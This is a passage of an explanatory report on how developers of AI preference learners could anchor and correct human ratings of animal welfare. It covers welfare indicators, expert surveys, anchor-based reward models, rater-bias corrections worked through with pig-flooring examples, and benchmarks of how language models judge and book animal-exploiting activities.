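A developer needs information from outside the ratings, called an anchor, to separate a hen's welfare from a bias that all the raters share. An anchor fixes the zero point or the unit of the welfare scale. Scientists can't measure a hen's welfare directly, but they can measure the causes and effects of her feelings.

### Signs of how an animal feels

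Animal welfare scientists can't measure welfare directly, so they rely on measurable signs of it, called indicators. *Semantic modelling of animal welfare explained* (Vonholdt-Wenker, Benthin and colleagues, 2026) sorts these indicators into twelve classes. Nine, including pain, illness, abnormal behaviour and activation of the body's stress systems, point to poor welfare. The other three, natural behaviour, preference and demand, point to good welfare.

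Behaviour is often the easiest evidence to record, since a lame hen may limp, sit more or call differently. But *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (2025) describes a debate over whether facial expressions and calls are unfiltered signs of feeling or signals that evolved for communication and can fail to match what the animal feels. Browning gives the example of prey animals, which tend to keep quiet when in pain because a cry could attract predators.

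Heart rate and stress hormones can show that an animal is aroused, but not whether the arousal is pleasant. *A functional framework for a comprehensive study of welfare in fishes* (2025) points out that a fast heartbeat could mean that an animal is excited about a reward or afraid of a punishment.

A preference test shows which of two things a hen picks, and a demand test shows how much effort she will make to get one. For example, researchers can put litter for dust-bathing behind a door and make the door heavier until she stops pushing it. If she pushes as hard for litter as she does for food after a few hours without eating, the litter evidently matters to her about as much as food does at that point. These results don't depend on anyone's opinion of hens, but they show only how strongly a hen wants one thing compared with another. As Browning notes, people sometimes want what is bad for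 them, and hens may too.

Researchers can test for the effect of mood on judgement. For example, they might teach a dog that a bowl on the left contains food and a bowl on the right is empty, then put a bowl in the middle. They interpret a quick approach as optimism, and optimism as a sign of a good mood. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (2026) reviews experiments of this type.

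### Checking a sign against a state nobody can observe

Scientists can check a new thermometer against one that works, but they have no working instrument for measuring welfare. They can observe how welfare indicators change, but never how welfare itself changes with them. In *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, Browning (2023) asks what they could check the indicators against instead.

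Browning's answer depends on a distinction between causal indicators, which influence welfare, and effect indicators, which welfare influences. Food and company are causal indicators, and calls and heart rate are effect indicators. The method has four steps, which Browning illustrates with a 2015 experiment on goats by Briefer and colleagues:

1. **Make a plausible assumption about one indicator.** Goats that can reach food feel better than goats that can see it but not reach it.
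2. **Test an indicator of the other type.** Give some goats food, keep it from others, and see whether ear position, calls or heart rate change.
3. **Repeat the test with a different assumption.** Goats in company feel better than goats on their own. See whether the same ear positions or calls separate these two conditions as well.
4. **Use the indicators that pass to test others.** If a certain call reliably accompanies both kinds of bad condition, use it to find out whether goats dislike a new type of floor.

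One of the two indicators in a test has to be a cause of how the animal feels, and the other has to be an effect. An experimenter who changes one effect, such as by slowing a goat's heart, shouldn't expect its ears to move, because the ears respond to how the goat feels and not to its pulse. Two causes also need not vary together, since a goat can have plenty of food and no company.

Repeating the test protects the result from a mistake in any one assumption. Browning takes this idea from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who compared long chains of reasoning with separate lines of evidence. If a conclusion depends on a chain of five steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. Each separate line of evidence, by contrast, makes it less likely that the conclusion is an accident. For example, if the call had nothing to do with welfare, it would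 be a coincidence for it to change with both food and company.

### When the tests share a mistake

Separate tests provide this much evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose a bad indicator has a 20% chance of passing each test. If the errors are independent, it passes all three tests 0.8% of the time. But suppose half of that 20% comes from an assumption that all three tests share. Then there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and the indicator passes all three for that reason, which brings its total chance of passing all three to just over 10%. Adding more tests that share the assumption can't lower that chance below 10%.

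Arousal could cause such a mistake in an experiment like the one with goats. If the bad conditions always cause more arousal than the good ones, heart rate will pass both the food test and the company test, although it measures only arousal. A researcher who then used heart rate to judge the welfare of hens would conclude that a hen rushing towards mealworms was miserable. Researchers can avoid this by including an exciting good condition, such as waiting for a treat, and a dull bad one, such as a long spell in a bare pen.

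Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, lists five ways to validate an indicator of bad feelings and the assumption behind each.

| Source of validation | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People who can report the feeling | Drooling and groaning as signs of nausea in dogs | Humans and the other species share the relevant biology |
| Conditions the animal avoids | Keeping still as a sign of distress in zebrafish, which do it more in tanks they dislike | Avoidance reflects a bad feeling |
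| Threats to survival or reproduction | Repetitive biting of cage bars by mice that lost their mothers too early | Animals evolved to feel bad when something threatened their survival or reproduction |
| Drugs that change feelings | Hiding in the enclosed parts of a raised maze, which anti-anxiety drugs reduce | The drugs change the animal's feelings in the way we think |
| Indicators that have already passed | Facial signs of pain that go with lameness and tooth-grinding | The older indicators are valid |

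Mason recommends trusting an indicator more the more of these tests it passes. But passing five tests doesn't provide five independent pieces of evidence, because some of the tests share assumptions. The tests that use human reports and drugs both depend on the animal resembling us, so both are weaker for a fish and weaker still for a prawn. The tests that use avoidance and threats to survival both depend on evolution having made animals feel bad about harm, instead of just making them move away from it.

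All five assume that the animal has welfare to measure. A robot vacuum cleaner that returned to its charger and backed away from stairs would pass a version of the avoidance test without feeling anything. Few scientists would take seriously the possibility that hens feel nothing, but much of the disagreement about insects is over whether they feel anything. Robust agreement among indicators is therefore good evidence of whether an animal's welfare is improving or worsening, if it has any, but much weaker evidence of whether it has any or how intense its feelings are.

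A valid indicator can also miss a lot of suffering. Mason gives the example of weight loss, which fails to reveal suffering when an animal falls ill too fast to get thin, or when fluid buildup hides the loss.

### What animal behaviour researchers believe

If indicators can't settle how much an animal feels, a developer might ask experts. In *Animal emotions and consciousness* (2024), Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues surveyed 100 animal behaviour researchers, from students to professors, about eight groups of animals. For each group, the table shows how many researchers thought that most or nearly all members have emotions, how confident the researchers were on average, and how many of those who rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 gave the same answer.

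| Animals | Most or nearly all have emotions | Average confidence, 1 to 5 | Same answer among confident respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human primates | 98% | 4.5 | Not given |
| Other mammals | 89% | 4.2 | 96% |
| Birds | 78% | 3.7 | 95% |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | 72% | 3.2 | 95% |
| Fish | 53% | 2.9 | 81% |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 49% | 2.8 | 85% |
| Insects | 25% | 2.5 | 45% |
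| Other invertebrates | 21% | 2.4 | 38% |

Researchers credited fewer animals with emotions in the groups they were less sure about, and average confidence closely predicted the answers across the eight groups (R² = 0.92). Zipple and colleagues call this a conservative bias, in which scientists who don't know whether an animal has emotions assume that it doesn't. One respondent, who denied consciousness to every non-human animal, explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess." A learner that treated the 25% for insects as a considered judgment would mistake uncertainty for evidence that insects lack emotions. The confident respondents aren't necessarily a better guide, because people who already believe that fish have emotions may also be more willing to say they are sure.

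The respondents surely know more about animals than most raters do, but not always about the animals in question. Only 2% studied octopuses or their relatives, and Zipple and colleagues suggest that films and popular books may have shaped opinions of them. Only 38% thought scientists can measure animal emotions with existing techniques, so most respondents can't have based their answers on measurements they trusted. Experts may also make some of the same mistakes as the public. While 81% said an animal doesn't have to be closely related to humans to have emotions, 68% admitted that closeness to humans had influenced their answers. Similarly, 91% said an animal doesn't need facial expressions to have emotions, but 51% admitted that facial expressions had influenced their answers.

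The survey may have attracted researchers who sympathise with animals. Zipple and colleagues recruited through university departments and Twitter, and they assume that respondents were unusually interested in the subject. Of the respondents, 89% saw a risk in ignoring animals' emotions, but only 49% saw a risk in projecting human experience onto animals. Marcela Benítez, one of the researchers behind the survey, said in Emory University's *A Snapshot of Scientific Thought on Emotions in Animals* that this "seems like a big shift". In the mid-twentieth century, leading behaviourists rejected the study of animal emotions as unscientific, so a developer who had asked the experts then would have got a very different anchor for the scale. Better evidence explains some of the change, but probably not all of it.

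Professional interests could bias experts in the other direction. Someone who experiments on mice has a motive to believe that mice feel little, much as someone who eats meat has a motive to believe the same of pigs. This is especially awkward in consciousness research, because the more an animal's mind resembles ours, the more useful it is to study and the harder it is to justify experimenting on it. Neuroscientists in the survey gave similar answers to everyone else, which is mildly reassuring, but there were only 26 of them, and a person's field is a crude guide to what they do to animals. A researcher who has spent years with the same monkeys may also become fond of them.

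*Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals* (Jaeger, Leach and Zipple, 2025) describes a study designed to compare a nationally representative sample of 444 US adults with 100 animal researchers. Because there is no clear benchmark for animals' minds, the study uses the experts as the standard for whether the public attributes too much to animals, as research on anthropomorphism suggests, or too little, as research on mind denial suggests. The comparison can show which group is more sceptical, but if they differ, either could be wrong. If the public turned out to be more sceptical, the experts might know better, or their field might attract people who already sympathise with animals. Even if the two groups agreed, both might be relying on how human an animal looks.

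A more basic limitation is that both surveys are about whether animals have emotions or consciousness, not how strong their feelings are, which a preference learner also needs to estimate. Most people may already accept that animals have some feelings. Nelder (2026) reports that children and adults in 15 countries generally credited animals with feelings, and that cultures differed more over whether those feelings were like a human's. Somebody can be certain that birds have emotions without knowing whether a hen's broken bone hurts as much as a dog's. Expert opinion can therefore help a developer decide which animals to include in the model, but surveys like these don't supply a unit for measuring how strongly those animals feel.

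### Why two anchors are enough for a reward model

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve a statistical version of the problem. Their reward model gives each answer two numbers, an average reward r and a standard deviation s, which is larger when people's judgements of the answer vary more. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

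where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose that A leads by 2 points and the standard deviations are 1.2 and 1.6. The square root is then 2, and Φ(1) is 84%. If A led by 20 points and the standard deviations were 12 and 16, the answer would still be 84%. Comparisons alone therefore can't fix the unit of this model, however many raters take part. As in the Bradley-Terry model, they can't fix the zero point either.

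Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per answer fix both. Each label records whether the answer reaches a threshold, such as "acceptable" or "excellent". If τ₁ and τ₂ are the lower and higher thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of judgements reaching them, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

The same calculation would work for judgements about hens, although Fang and colleagues don't discuss animals. The lower threshold could be the state of a hen with an untreated fracture, set at −10, and the higher one a neutral state, neither good nor bad for the hen, set at 0. If 97.7% of raters watching another hen say that she is at least as well off as the hen with the fracture, and 30.9% say that she is at neutral or better, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −0.5. The standard deviation is then 10 / 2.5 = 4, and the average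 judgement is −10 + 4 × 2 = −2. A single threshold would give only one equation, which isn't enough to find both the average and the standard deviation.

In simulations, the model with anchors recovered the true averages and standard deviations, but models trained only on comparisons didn't. Anchors helped less consistently on real data. After training on one set of human preferences, the three versions with anchors picked the better answer 78.4% to 82.1% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 73.2% for the model without anchors. On another benchmark, two versions with anchors scored 56.3% and 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

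These anchors fix the scale of the raters' judgements, not the scale of welfare. Suppose a hen's welfare is −4, and all the raters have an accurate idea of neutral but overestimate her welfare by 2 points. The calculation then gives −2. The anchor labels in Fang and colleagues' experiments also came from other AI models, and the thresholds were points in the distribution of those models' scores. This works mathematically, but if a developer did the same for hens, the results would reflect the other models' assumptions about hens.

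### A neutral hen and a hen in pain

The reference points that fix a welfare scale have to be real hens whose states are known from something other than ratings. Suppose a developer has footage of hens in a neutral state and hens with untreated fractures. Raters score both groups without knowing which is which, and the neutral hens average +1 while the hens with fractures average −4. If we define the two states as 0 and −10, each rating point corresponds to 2 points of welfare. A third hen with an average rating of −2 is 3 rating points below the neutral hens, so her welfare is −6. This method corrects the ratings even if every rater shifts all scores by the same amount and shrinks all differences by the same proportion.

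Within one species, this is a reasonable use of anchors, because hens of the same breed and age have similar nervous systems, so a fracture probably feels roughly as bad to one as to another. The arbitrary choice of −10 also doesn't matter as long as the developer compares hens only with hens. If the neutral state is a true zero, the scale also supports statements such as "this hen is twice as badly off as that one". Browning (2022) argues in *The Measurability of subjective animal welfare* that subjective welfare can in principle be measured on such a scale, as well as on scales that show only order or only differences.

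The painful anchor is the easier one to find. Vets can confirm that a hen has a fracture, and if she moves more normally after a painkiller, that is further evidence that the fracture hurt. Nobody needs to injure a hen, because farms already have injured ones.

The neutral anchor is harder to fix. One candidate is a state that a hen will work neither to leave nor to prolong, but whether she will work depends on what else is available. Normal conditions are a poor substitute because they may themselves be bad for her. If a developer set an ordinary cage at 0 when the hens in it were at −3, every hen would seem 3 points better off than she was. Mason criticises the European Union's rules on animal experiments for classifying procedures as mild, moderate or severe on the assumption that a conventional cage is neutral, although such cages cause cumulative stress.

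Two anchors also can't show whether the scale is linear between them. A fracture is a convenient reference because the pain is obvious, but the pain that raters overlook is usually subtle. Suppose raters correctly score neutral hens at 0 and hens with fractures at −10, but score a hen with sore feet at −1 when her welfare is really −5. The raters would look accurate at both anchors, so the correction would leave her score at −1. A developer would need reference points between the anchors, such as hens with mild lameness, but the evidence about how those hens feel is less certain.

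### Labels that only look like a gold standard

Developers of AI tools for farms already train them on a gold standard, a set of reference labels that they treat as correct. Foris, Sheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI for One Welfare* that some of these labels are poor. Observers who score lameness or ear position may disagree with one another and with their own earlier scores. A tool trained on labels from only a few farms may also work poorly on others.

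A bad gold standard can make the better of two tools look worse. Suppose 30 of 100 cows are lame, and the labeller notices 18 of them and raises no false alarms. A tool that correctly identifies all 30 appears to have raised 12 false alarms, while a tool that makes the same mistakes as the labeller gets a perfect score. A developer who chose by score would keep the tool that misses 12 lame cows.

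Foris and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to judge whether parts of cows were clean or dirty. With the rest of the picture removed, it recognised every dirty hind leg but called roughly six in ten clean ones dirty. Newer models may well do better. The mistake was easy to detect because dirt is visible and two experts had labelled the photographs. A similar overestimate of pain would be much harder to detect.

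Agreement among experts about which indicators to trust isn't enough to fix the scale. *Exploring the induction and measurement of positive affective state in equines* (2025) reports that experts agreed that several ways of assessing horses' emotions were reliable. One was qualitative behaviour assessment, the method with which students scored the same hens differently when they thought the farm was organic. When experts choose the indicators, the indicators and expert opinion are not independent anchors for the scale.

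Somebody also has to combine the indicators into one number, and Foris and colleagues say there is no settled way to weight them. Vonholdt-Wenker and colleagues describe a method that breaks published findings down into rules and scores each effect on welfare. Evidence of pain can count for up to −5, for example, and evidence of abnormal behaviour for up to −3. In preliminary trials, modellers agreed with their own earlier work about 80% of the time, but with one another only about 40% to 54%. Vonholdt-Wenker and colleagues wrote more detailed rules to improve agreement. Until such rules work, the overall score depends heavily on who calculates it, and an anchor should remove that sort of variation.

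### Comparing hens with dogs

Suppose a developer repeats the exercise for dogs, with a neutral dog at 0 and a dog with an untreated fracture at −10. A treatment moves a hen from −10 to −4, a gain of 6 hen points, and a dog from −10 to −6, a gain of 4 dog points. The hen benefits more if a hen point is worth more than two-thirds of a dog point. The anchors don't show whether it is, because a fracture may hurt one animal more than the other even though both are scored −10.

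Browning illustrates the problem with two otters, Paddy and Sneezy, and invented scores for how strongly they react to things. Given crayfish, Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. Over all the conditions that they experience, from worst to best, Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. There are two ways to compare them:

- **Assume the same capacity.** If the best and worst states feel equally intense to both otters, what matters is how far each reaction lies along that otter's own range. Paddy's is (200 − 15) / 335 = 0.55 and Sneezy's is (100 − 2) / 178 = 0.55, so they enjoy the crayfish equally.
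- **Assume the same response.** If a given score reflects the same feeling in both otters, Paddy enjoys the crayfish twice as much.

The scores fit both conclusions. Treating a point on a hen's score as equal to a point on a dog's means assuming that the two animals have the same capacity for welfare. Browning observes that the few welfare scientists who have written about comparing species tend to assume this without defending it.

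Biology can make either assumption more or less plausible. The brain structures that produce feelings appear to have a common origin at least across mammals, which supports comparing a dog with a pig more than comparing a dog with a hen. The same response can also mean different things in different species, as when mice urinate in a new place to mark it with their scent but rats do so out of fear. If one animal reacts more strongly than another on many unrelated indicators, that is some evidence that it feels more, unless a single part of the brain controls them all. Counting neurons still requires an assumption about how the intensity of feeling increases with the number of neurons.

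Browning thinks neither assumption is likely to hold for animals as different as a lion and a lungfish. A developer could then work with a range. If the evidence suggested only that a hen point was worth between 0.3 and 1 dog points, the hen's gain of 6 would be worth between 1.8 and 6 dog points, and we couldn't say whether it was larger than the dog's gain of 4. But if the dog gained only 1 point, the hen would gain more anywhere in the range.

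Browning also considers giving each animal's best possible life equal importance, even if one species feels things more intensely. A developer could defend that rule as fair, but it would set the weight v that each animal receives without determining how much a hen feels compared with a dog.

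## Building corrections into a preference learner

Once outside evidence has narrowed down how an animal is faring, a developer can return to the ratings and ask which answers the raters would have preferred if they had that evidence. The developer could do this by combining methods that researchers have so far studied separately.

### From separate questions to a range of rewards

The procedure would have six steps:

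1. **Ask about facts and importance separately.** This follows Coyne's advice to split annotation into dimensions. Ask each rater how much a change would improve the animals' welfare. Then state the size of the improvement, vary it from question to question, and ask which answer the rater would choose. Collect the usual choices as well, with no improvement stated.
2. **Estimate each rater's belief and weight.** The factual answer gives the belief, b. The weight, v, comes from how the rater's choices respond to the stated improvement. If the reward gap implied by those choices grows by 0.8 for each extra point of welfare, v is 0.8. The gap that remains when the stated improvement is zero shows how much the rater prefers one answer for other reasons, such as convenience.
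3. **Test the estimates on the usual choices.** If v × b and the other reasons don't predict what a rater chose when no improvement was stated, leave that rater's answers uncorrected. This will happen, because, as Lang and Forré concede, nobody has an explicit list of the features that people's evaluations depend on.
4. **Replace the belief.** Use a range from outside evidence, on a scale fixed by anchors.
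5. **Recombine.** Multiply each end of the range by the rater's own weight and add the rater's other reasons back in.
6. **Carry the range through to the reward.** Train one reward model on the labels from each end. If both models rank two answers in the same order, the correction supports that order. If they disagree, the evidence doesn't show which answer the chatbot should prefer.

### Three raters and a floor for pigs

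Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot what floor to put in a pig shed. Answer A recommends slatted concrete, which is easy to clean, and answer B recommends a solid floor covered with straw. Three raters, Dora, Emil and Farah, each give A a 1.5-point advantage for convenience.

Dora thinks that straw would improve a pig's welfare by 0.5 points, and gives each point a weight of 0.8. B therefore gains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points and trails by 1.1, so by the Bradley-Terry formula Dora chooses it 25% of the time. Emil thinks that straw would improve welfare by 4 points, but gives each point a weight of 0.1. B again gains 0.4 points, so Emil also chooses it 25% of the time.

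Now suppose that observations of pigs on both floors put the improvement between 2 and 5 points.

| Rater | Believed improvement | Weight | Chooses B before correction | Chooses B if the improvement is 2 | Chooses B if the improvement is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.5 | 0.8 | 25% | 52% | 92% |
| Emil | 4 | 0.1 | 25% | 21% | 27% |
| Farah | 2 | 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 73% |
| Average | | | 29% | 37% | 64% |

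The correction changes Dora's choices a lot and Emil's hardly at all, because Emil already knew that straw helps pigs and mostly preferred the convenience. At the lower end of the range, Emil's support for B falls, because Emil had believed the improvement was larger.

Before the correction, the average share choosing B is 29%, which corresponds to a reward for B that is 0.9 points below A's. Afterwards, B's reward is between 0.5 points below A's and 0.6 above it. If the raters' weights could also be 20% lower or higher than estimated, the average share choosing B could be from 33% to 69%.

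A developer who used only the midpoint of the evidence, 3.5 points, would get an average of 53% and train the chatbot to prefer B slightly. The range shows that the evidence doesn't justify either ranking. With the estimated weights, the average passes 50% when the improvement is about 3.2 points, so the developer needs better evidence about pigs on straw more than they need a fourth rater.

### Raters whose weights are unstable

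The second step assumes that each rater has a weight to estimate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer annotation questions without a settled preference. In two sets of human feedback, they compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 20% of pairs were inconsistent in one set and 36% in the other.

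Some of the differences were extreme. One person scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Among the pairs the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

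Ghafouri and colleagues did not analyse questions about animals separately. But few people have ever had to decide how much convenience a pig's comfort is worth, so many raters may make up an answer on the spot. A developer should therefore ask for the weight at least twice, in different words and on different days. If Farah's weight was 0.2 on Monday and 0.8 on Thursday, her corrected support for B at the midpoint of the evidence would be 31% or 79%, depending on the day. Averaging the two weights would give 0.5, which she did not express on either day.

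The remedy depends on why the answers vary. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding answers that don't reflect a preference, or giving them less weight, and improving the question when people construct a preference from whatever the question emphasises. If people have no view on how much pigs matter, better evidence about pigs can't give them one.

### Correcting one motive twice

A motive such as wanting to eat pork can lower a rater's belief that pigs can suffer, the weight they give to that suffering, or both. A developer who measures these effects in separate studies can easily correct for the same motive twice.

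Suppose that Gus, another invented rater, would believe that straw improves a pig's welfare by 4 points if he had no reason to deny it. He gives each point a weight of 0.5, so the improvement would be worth 2 points to him. His liking for pork lowers the belief to 2 points but doesn't change the weight, so he rates the improvement at 1 point.

A developer reads one study showing that this motive halves people's beliefs about how much pigs benefit, and another showing that it halves their ratings of improvements for pigs. The developer doubles Gus's belief because of the first study, then mistakes the lower ratings in the second for lower concern and doubles Gus's weight as well.

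| Correction | Belief × weight | Reward for B minus reward for A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Belief only | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Belief and weight | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2.5 | 92% |

The second correction is wrong because the ratings were low only because of the belief. A rating is the product of belief and weight, so if a motive halves both the ratings and the beliefs, it has not changed the weight. If ratings had fallen to a quarter while beliefs halved, the motive would also have halved the weight, and the developer would still have to decide whether that was a mistake.

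The same fault occurs if the developer replaces the belief with an outside estimate and then subtracts a measured bias from it. If the outside estimate is 4 and the developer adds back the 2 points that Gus had denied, the belief becomes 6.

### Changing the question or hiding the use

The simplest alternative is to ask raters which answer would leave the pigs better off. Dora, Emil and Farah all believe that straw helps, so apart from slips all three would choose B. This question removes the raters' weights and their taste for convenience from the votes, and it works as long as raters know which option is better for the animal. But it doesn't measure how much better, and a developer who used the votes directly as a reward would be training the chatbot as if nothing mattered except the pigs. The question also doesn't correct a mistake that all the raters share.

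The question could also include facts, such as how pigs behave on each floor. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) provides some evidence that this could work. In its human study, raters' beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities affected their preferences, and simple interventions could influence those beliefs. But raters have less reason to resist facts about a software agent than facts about animals they eat, and meat-eaters responded too weakly to favourable evidence about pigs.

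Hiding an animal's use would prevent a label such as "bound for slaughter" from influencing the rating. This assumes that raters can't guess the use and that knowing it wouldn't help them judge the animal's welfare. Neither is true of pigs on slatted concrete, because raters can tell from the floor that the pigs are farmed, and a farmed pig's age and breeding may affect how well it copes. Even if raters couldn't guess the use, their existing beliefs about pigs would still influence their ratings.

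### Giving some raters more influence

A developer could give vegetarians' answers more weight, on the assumption that they judge pigs' welfare more accurately. Suppose straw improves a pig's welfare by 4 points, but meat-eaters put the improvement at 1 and vegetarians put it at 3. Counting only vegetarians gives 3, which is as close to 4 as reweighting can get, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest answer.

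A developer who selects raters by diet also selects them by values. If the meat-eaters give each point of a pig's welfare a weight of 0.3 and the vegetarians give it 0.9, dropping the meat-eaters raises the value of straw from 0.3 points to 2.7. Correcting the meat-eaters' belief about straw's welfare benefit to 4 points and keeping their weight would raise it only to 1.2. By dropping them, the developer would be replacing one group's values with another's while appearing to fix a factual mistake.

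Choosing raters by knowledge is easier to defend for factual questions, but it assumes that people who know more about pigs are more accurate about the particular aspect being rated. That may not hold, since farmers who see their cows every day still missed many of the lame ones.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the results substantially, but may not improve them. In a dataset where people scored how harmful various prompts were, the more consistent annotators gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference. A rater who always answers that pigs feel nothing would also pass any consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether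 filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it by asking people about themselves.

### Subtracting a measured bias

If an experiment shows that raters score pigs 2 points too low, the developer could add 2 points to every score. This assumes that the experiment measured how far the ratings were from the truth, but most experiments have measured only how ratings differ between two descriptions. It also assumes that the bias is the same for other raters, other animals and other days.

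*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a bias that, if it exists, would change with raters' working conditions, such as weeks spent labelling violent material or comparisons that are themselves distressing. The paper illustrates the possible effect with assumed numbers. If strained raters produce 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, the overall preference rate for that kind of answer rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% increases the reward gap by 0.12.

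Training can magnify even a small difference in reward. In the ideal case, adding Δr to the reward gap between two answers multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives the first rather than the second by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. With a weak penalty of λ = 0.1, adding 0.12 to the gap more than triples the odds.

Suppose raters who had just watched slaughterhouse footage favoured sympathetic answers in this way. A developer who subtracted 0.12 from every such comparison would be right on average that week. The following week, with rested raters, the same subtraction would push the chatbot just as far in the other direction. It would be better to check, as the paper's proposed audit suggests, whether preferences drift with time on the task and with the share of distressing material a rater has recently seen.

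### Which differences count as errors

Dora's belief that straw barely helps pigs conflicts with the evidence, so it is a mistake on most moral views. Emil's weight of 0.1 doesn't conflict with any measurement, so it could only be a moral mistake, and moral views differ on whether it is one.

*Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) describes two objections to speciesism. On a welfarist account, it is wrong to discount suffering merely because of the sufferer's species. On an account based on fairness, species is as arbitrary a reason for unequal treatment as race. Someone who thinks people owe more to members of their own species would reject both. A developer who raises Emil's weight therefore takes a side in this moral disagreement, which correcting Dora's belief mostly doesn't require.

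Correcting a belief on someone's behalf is also a choice. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) asks whether an AI system should help a person smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe smoking is harmless. Helping would respect their choice, but acting on what they would want with accurate beliefs would protect their health. When a developer corrects for a rater's false beliefs about pigs, the correction mainly benefits the pigs, so the developer can't justify it just by saying that it serves the rater.

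The developer must also decide how far a belief has to be from the evidence to count as false. A tenth of a human's capacity for pleasure and suffering is well inside Rethink Priorities' range for pigs, so replacing a rater's figure of a tenth with the median of 0.515 would treat a contestable estimate as a fact. For shrimps, the median is 0.031 and the range is 0 to 1.149, so a rater who estimates zero is at the edge of the range. Being certain of zero would be an error, because the range also includes values above a human's.

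One cautious rule is to change only beliefs outside the range, and to move them only to its nearest edge. In the example of the floor, that would raise Dora's estimate from 0.5 to 2 and leave Emil's and Farah's unchanged. The average share choosing B would rise from 29% to 38%, rather than to as much as 64%. The rule protects raters from a developer's guesses, but it leaves the pigs worse off if the true improvement is closer to 5.

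Developers also choose which errors to look for. Raters may overestimate how much their pets understand and underestimate how much pigs do. A developer who corrected only the beliefs about pigs could describe each change as factual and still bias the result.

### Do the designers smuggle in their own values?

Someone could object that the corrected preferences are no longer the public's. In the example, 29% of choices favoured straw, but the developer might train on 64%, a figure no group of raters produced. Many people on the team that made the change may also have wanted that result. Coyne warns of something like "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its system as guided by independent raters but keeps much of the control itself. The company can then blame the raters if the chatbot upsets pig farmers.

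Leaving the ratings alone doesn't remove the designers' influence, since they already chose the raters and wrote the questions. But that is a poor excuse for adding more influence without telling anyone. There are three better replies:

- **Publish the correction.** If the developer releases the raters' original answers, the range for the pigs and the calculation, a critic can put in different numbers and see what changes. This exposes a bad correction, but it doesn't give the critic any power to stop it.
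- **Report both versions.** A statement that 29% of choices favoured straw, and that between 37% and 64% would do so after correction, shows how much of the result came from the developer. The developer must still pick a version to train on.
- **Correct only factual beliefs.** This keeps Emil's weight at 0.1 however much the designers dislike it. It also preserves any prejudice that Emil has expressed through the weight, and it isn't neutral when a rater's low belief came from low concern in the first place.

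The third reply answers most of the objection, because it prevents the most obvious way of imposing the designers' values. It works less well if the raters are meant to have authority over the chatbot rather than just supply evidence. A parliament's vote is still valid if it was based on a false statistic, and the parliament's statisticians aren't entitled to change the result.

In that case, the developer could give the outside evidence to a representative panel and let it vote again. Coyne thinks evidence and authority can sometimes be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries track the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. The panel could also decide in advance which kinds of belief the developer may correct. But it would include only humans, not pigs, and its members might resist the evidence for the same reasons as the original raters.

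### How language models treat different animals

Tests of existing language models show large differences by animal and by use. In the newer version of their test, Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 18 models 1,009 speciesist statements, such as praise for a pair of buffalo-hide boots. On average, the models called 37% of the statements morally wrong. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, which is no longer current.

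Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested models' behaviour instead of their opinions in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, tools for booking trips. Each request expressed enthusiasm for an experience without mentioning animal welfare. In all 13 scenarios, the option that best matched the request involved exploiting animals.

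| Animal or use | What the score measures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | Statements called morally wrong | 69.7% |
| Sheep | Statements called morally wrong | 27% |
| Fur | Statements called morally wrong | 54% |
| Laboratory testing | Statements called morally wrong | 50% |
| Hunting | Statements called morally wrong | 37% |
| Food | Statements called morally wrong | 32% |
| Leather | Statements called morally wrong | 30% |
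| Swimming with dolphins in Hawaii | Bookings that avoided the harmful option | 83% |
| Riding elephants in Thailand | Bookings that avoided the harmful option | 45% |
| Riding camels in Morocco | Bookings that avoided the harmful option | 2% |
| Visiting a marine park in Orlando | Bookings that avoided the harmful option | 1% |

The figures for sheep and leather come from a 2025 preprint by Jotautaitė and colleagues. It used 17 models and a slightly different set of statements, so small differences from the other rows mean little.

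A model that booked at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 19% and 40%. These low scores may reflect obedience more than indifference to animals, since the harmful option was always the closest match to what the user had asked for. Brazilek and colleagues have no figures for human travel agents, who might have booked many of the same trips.

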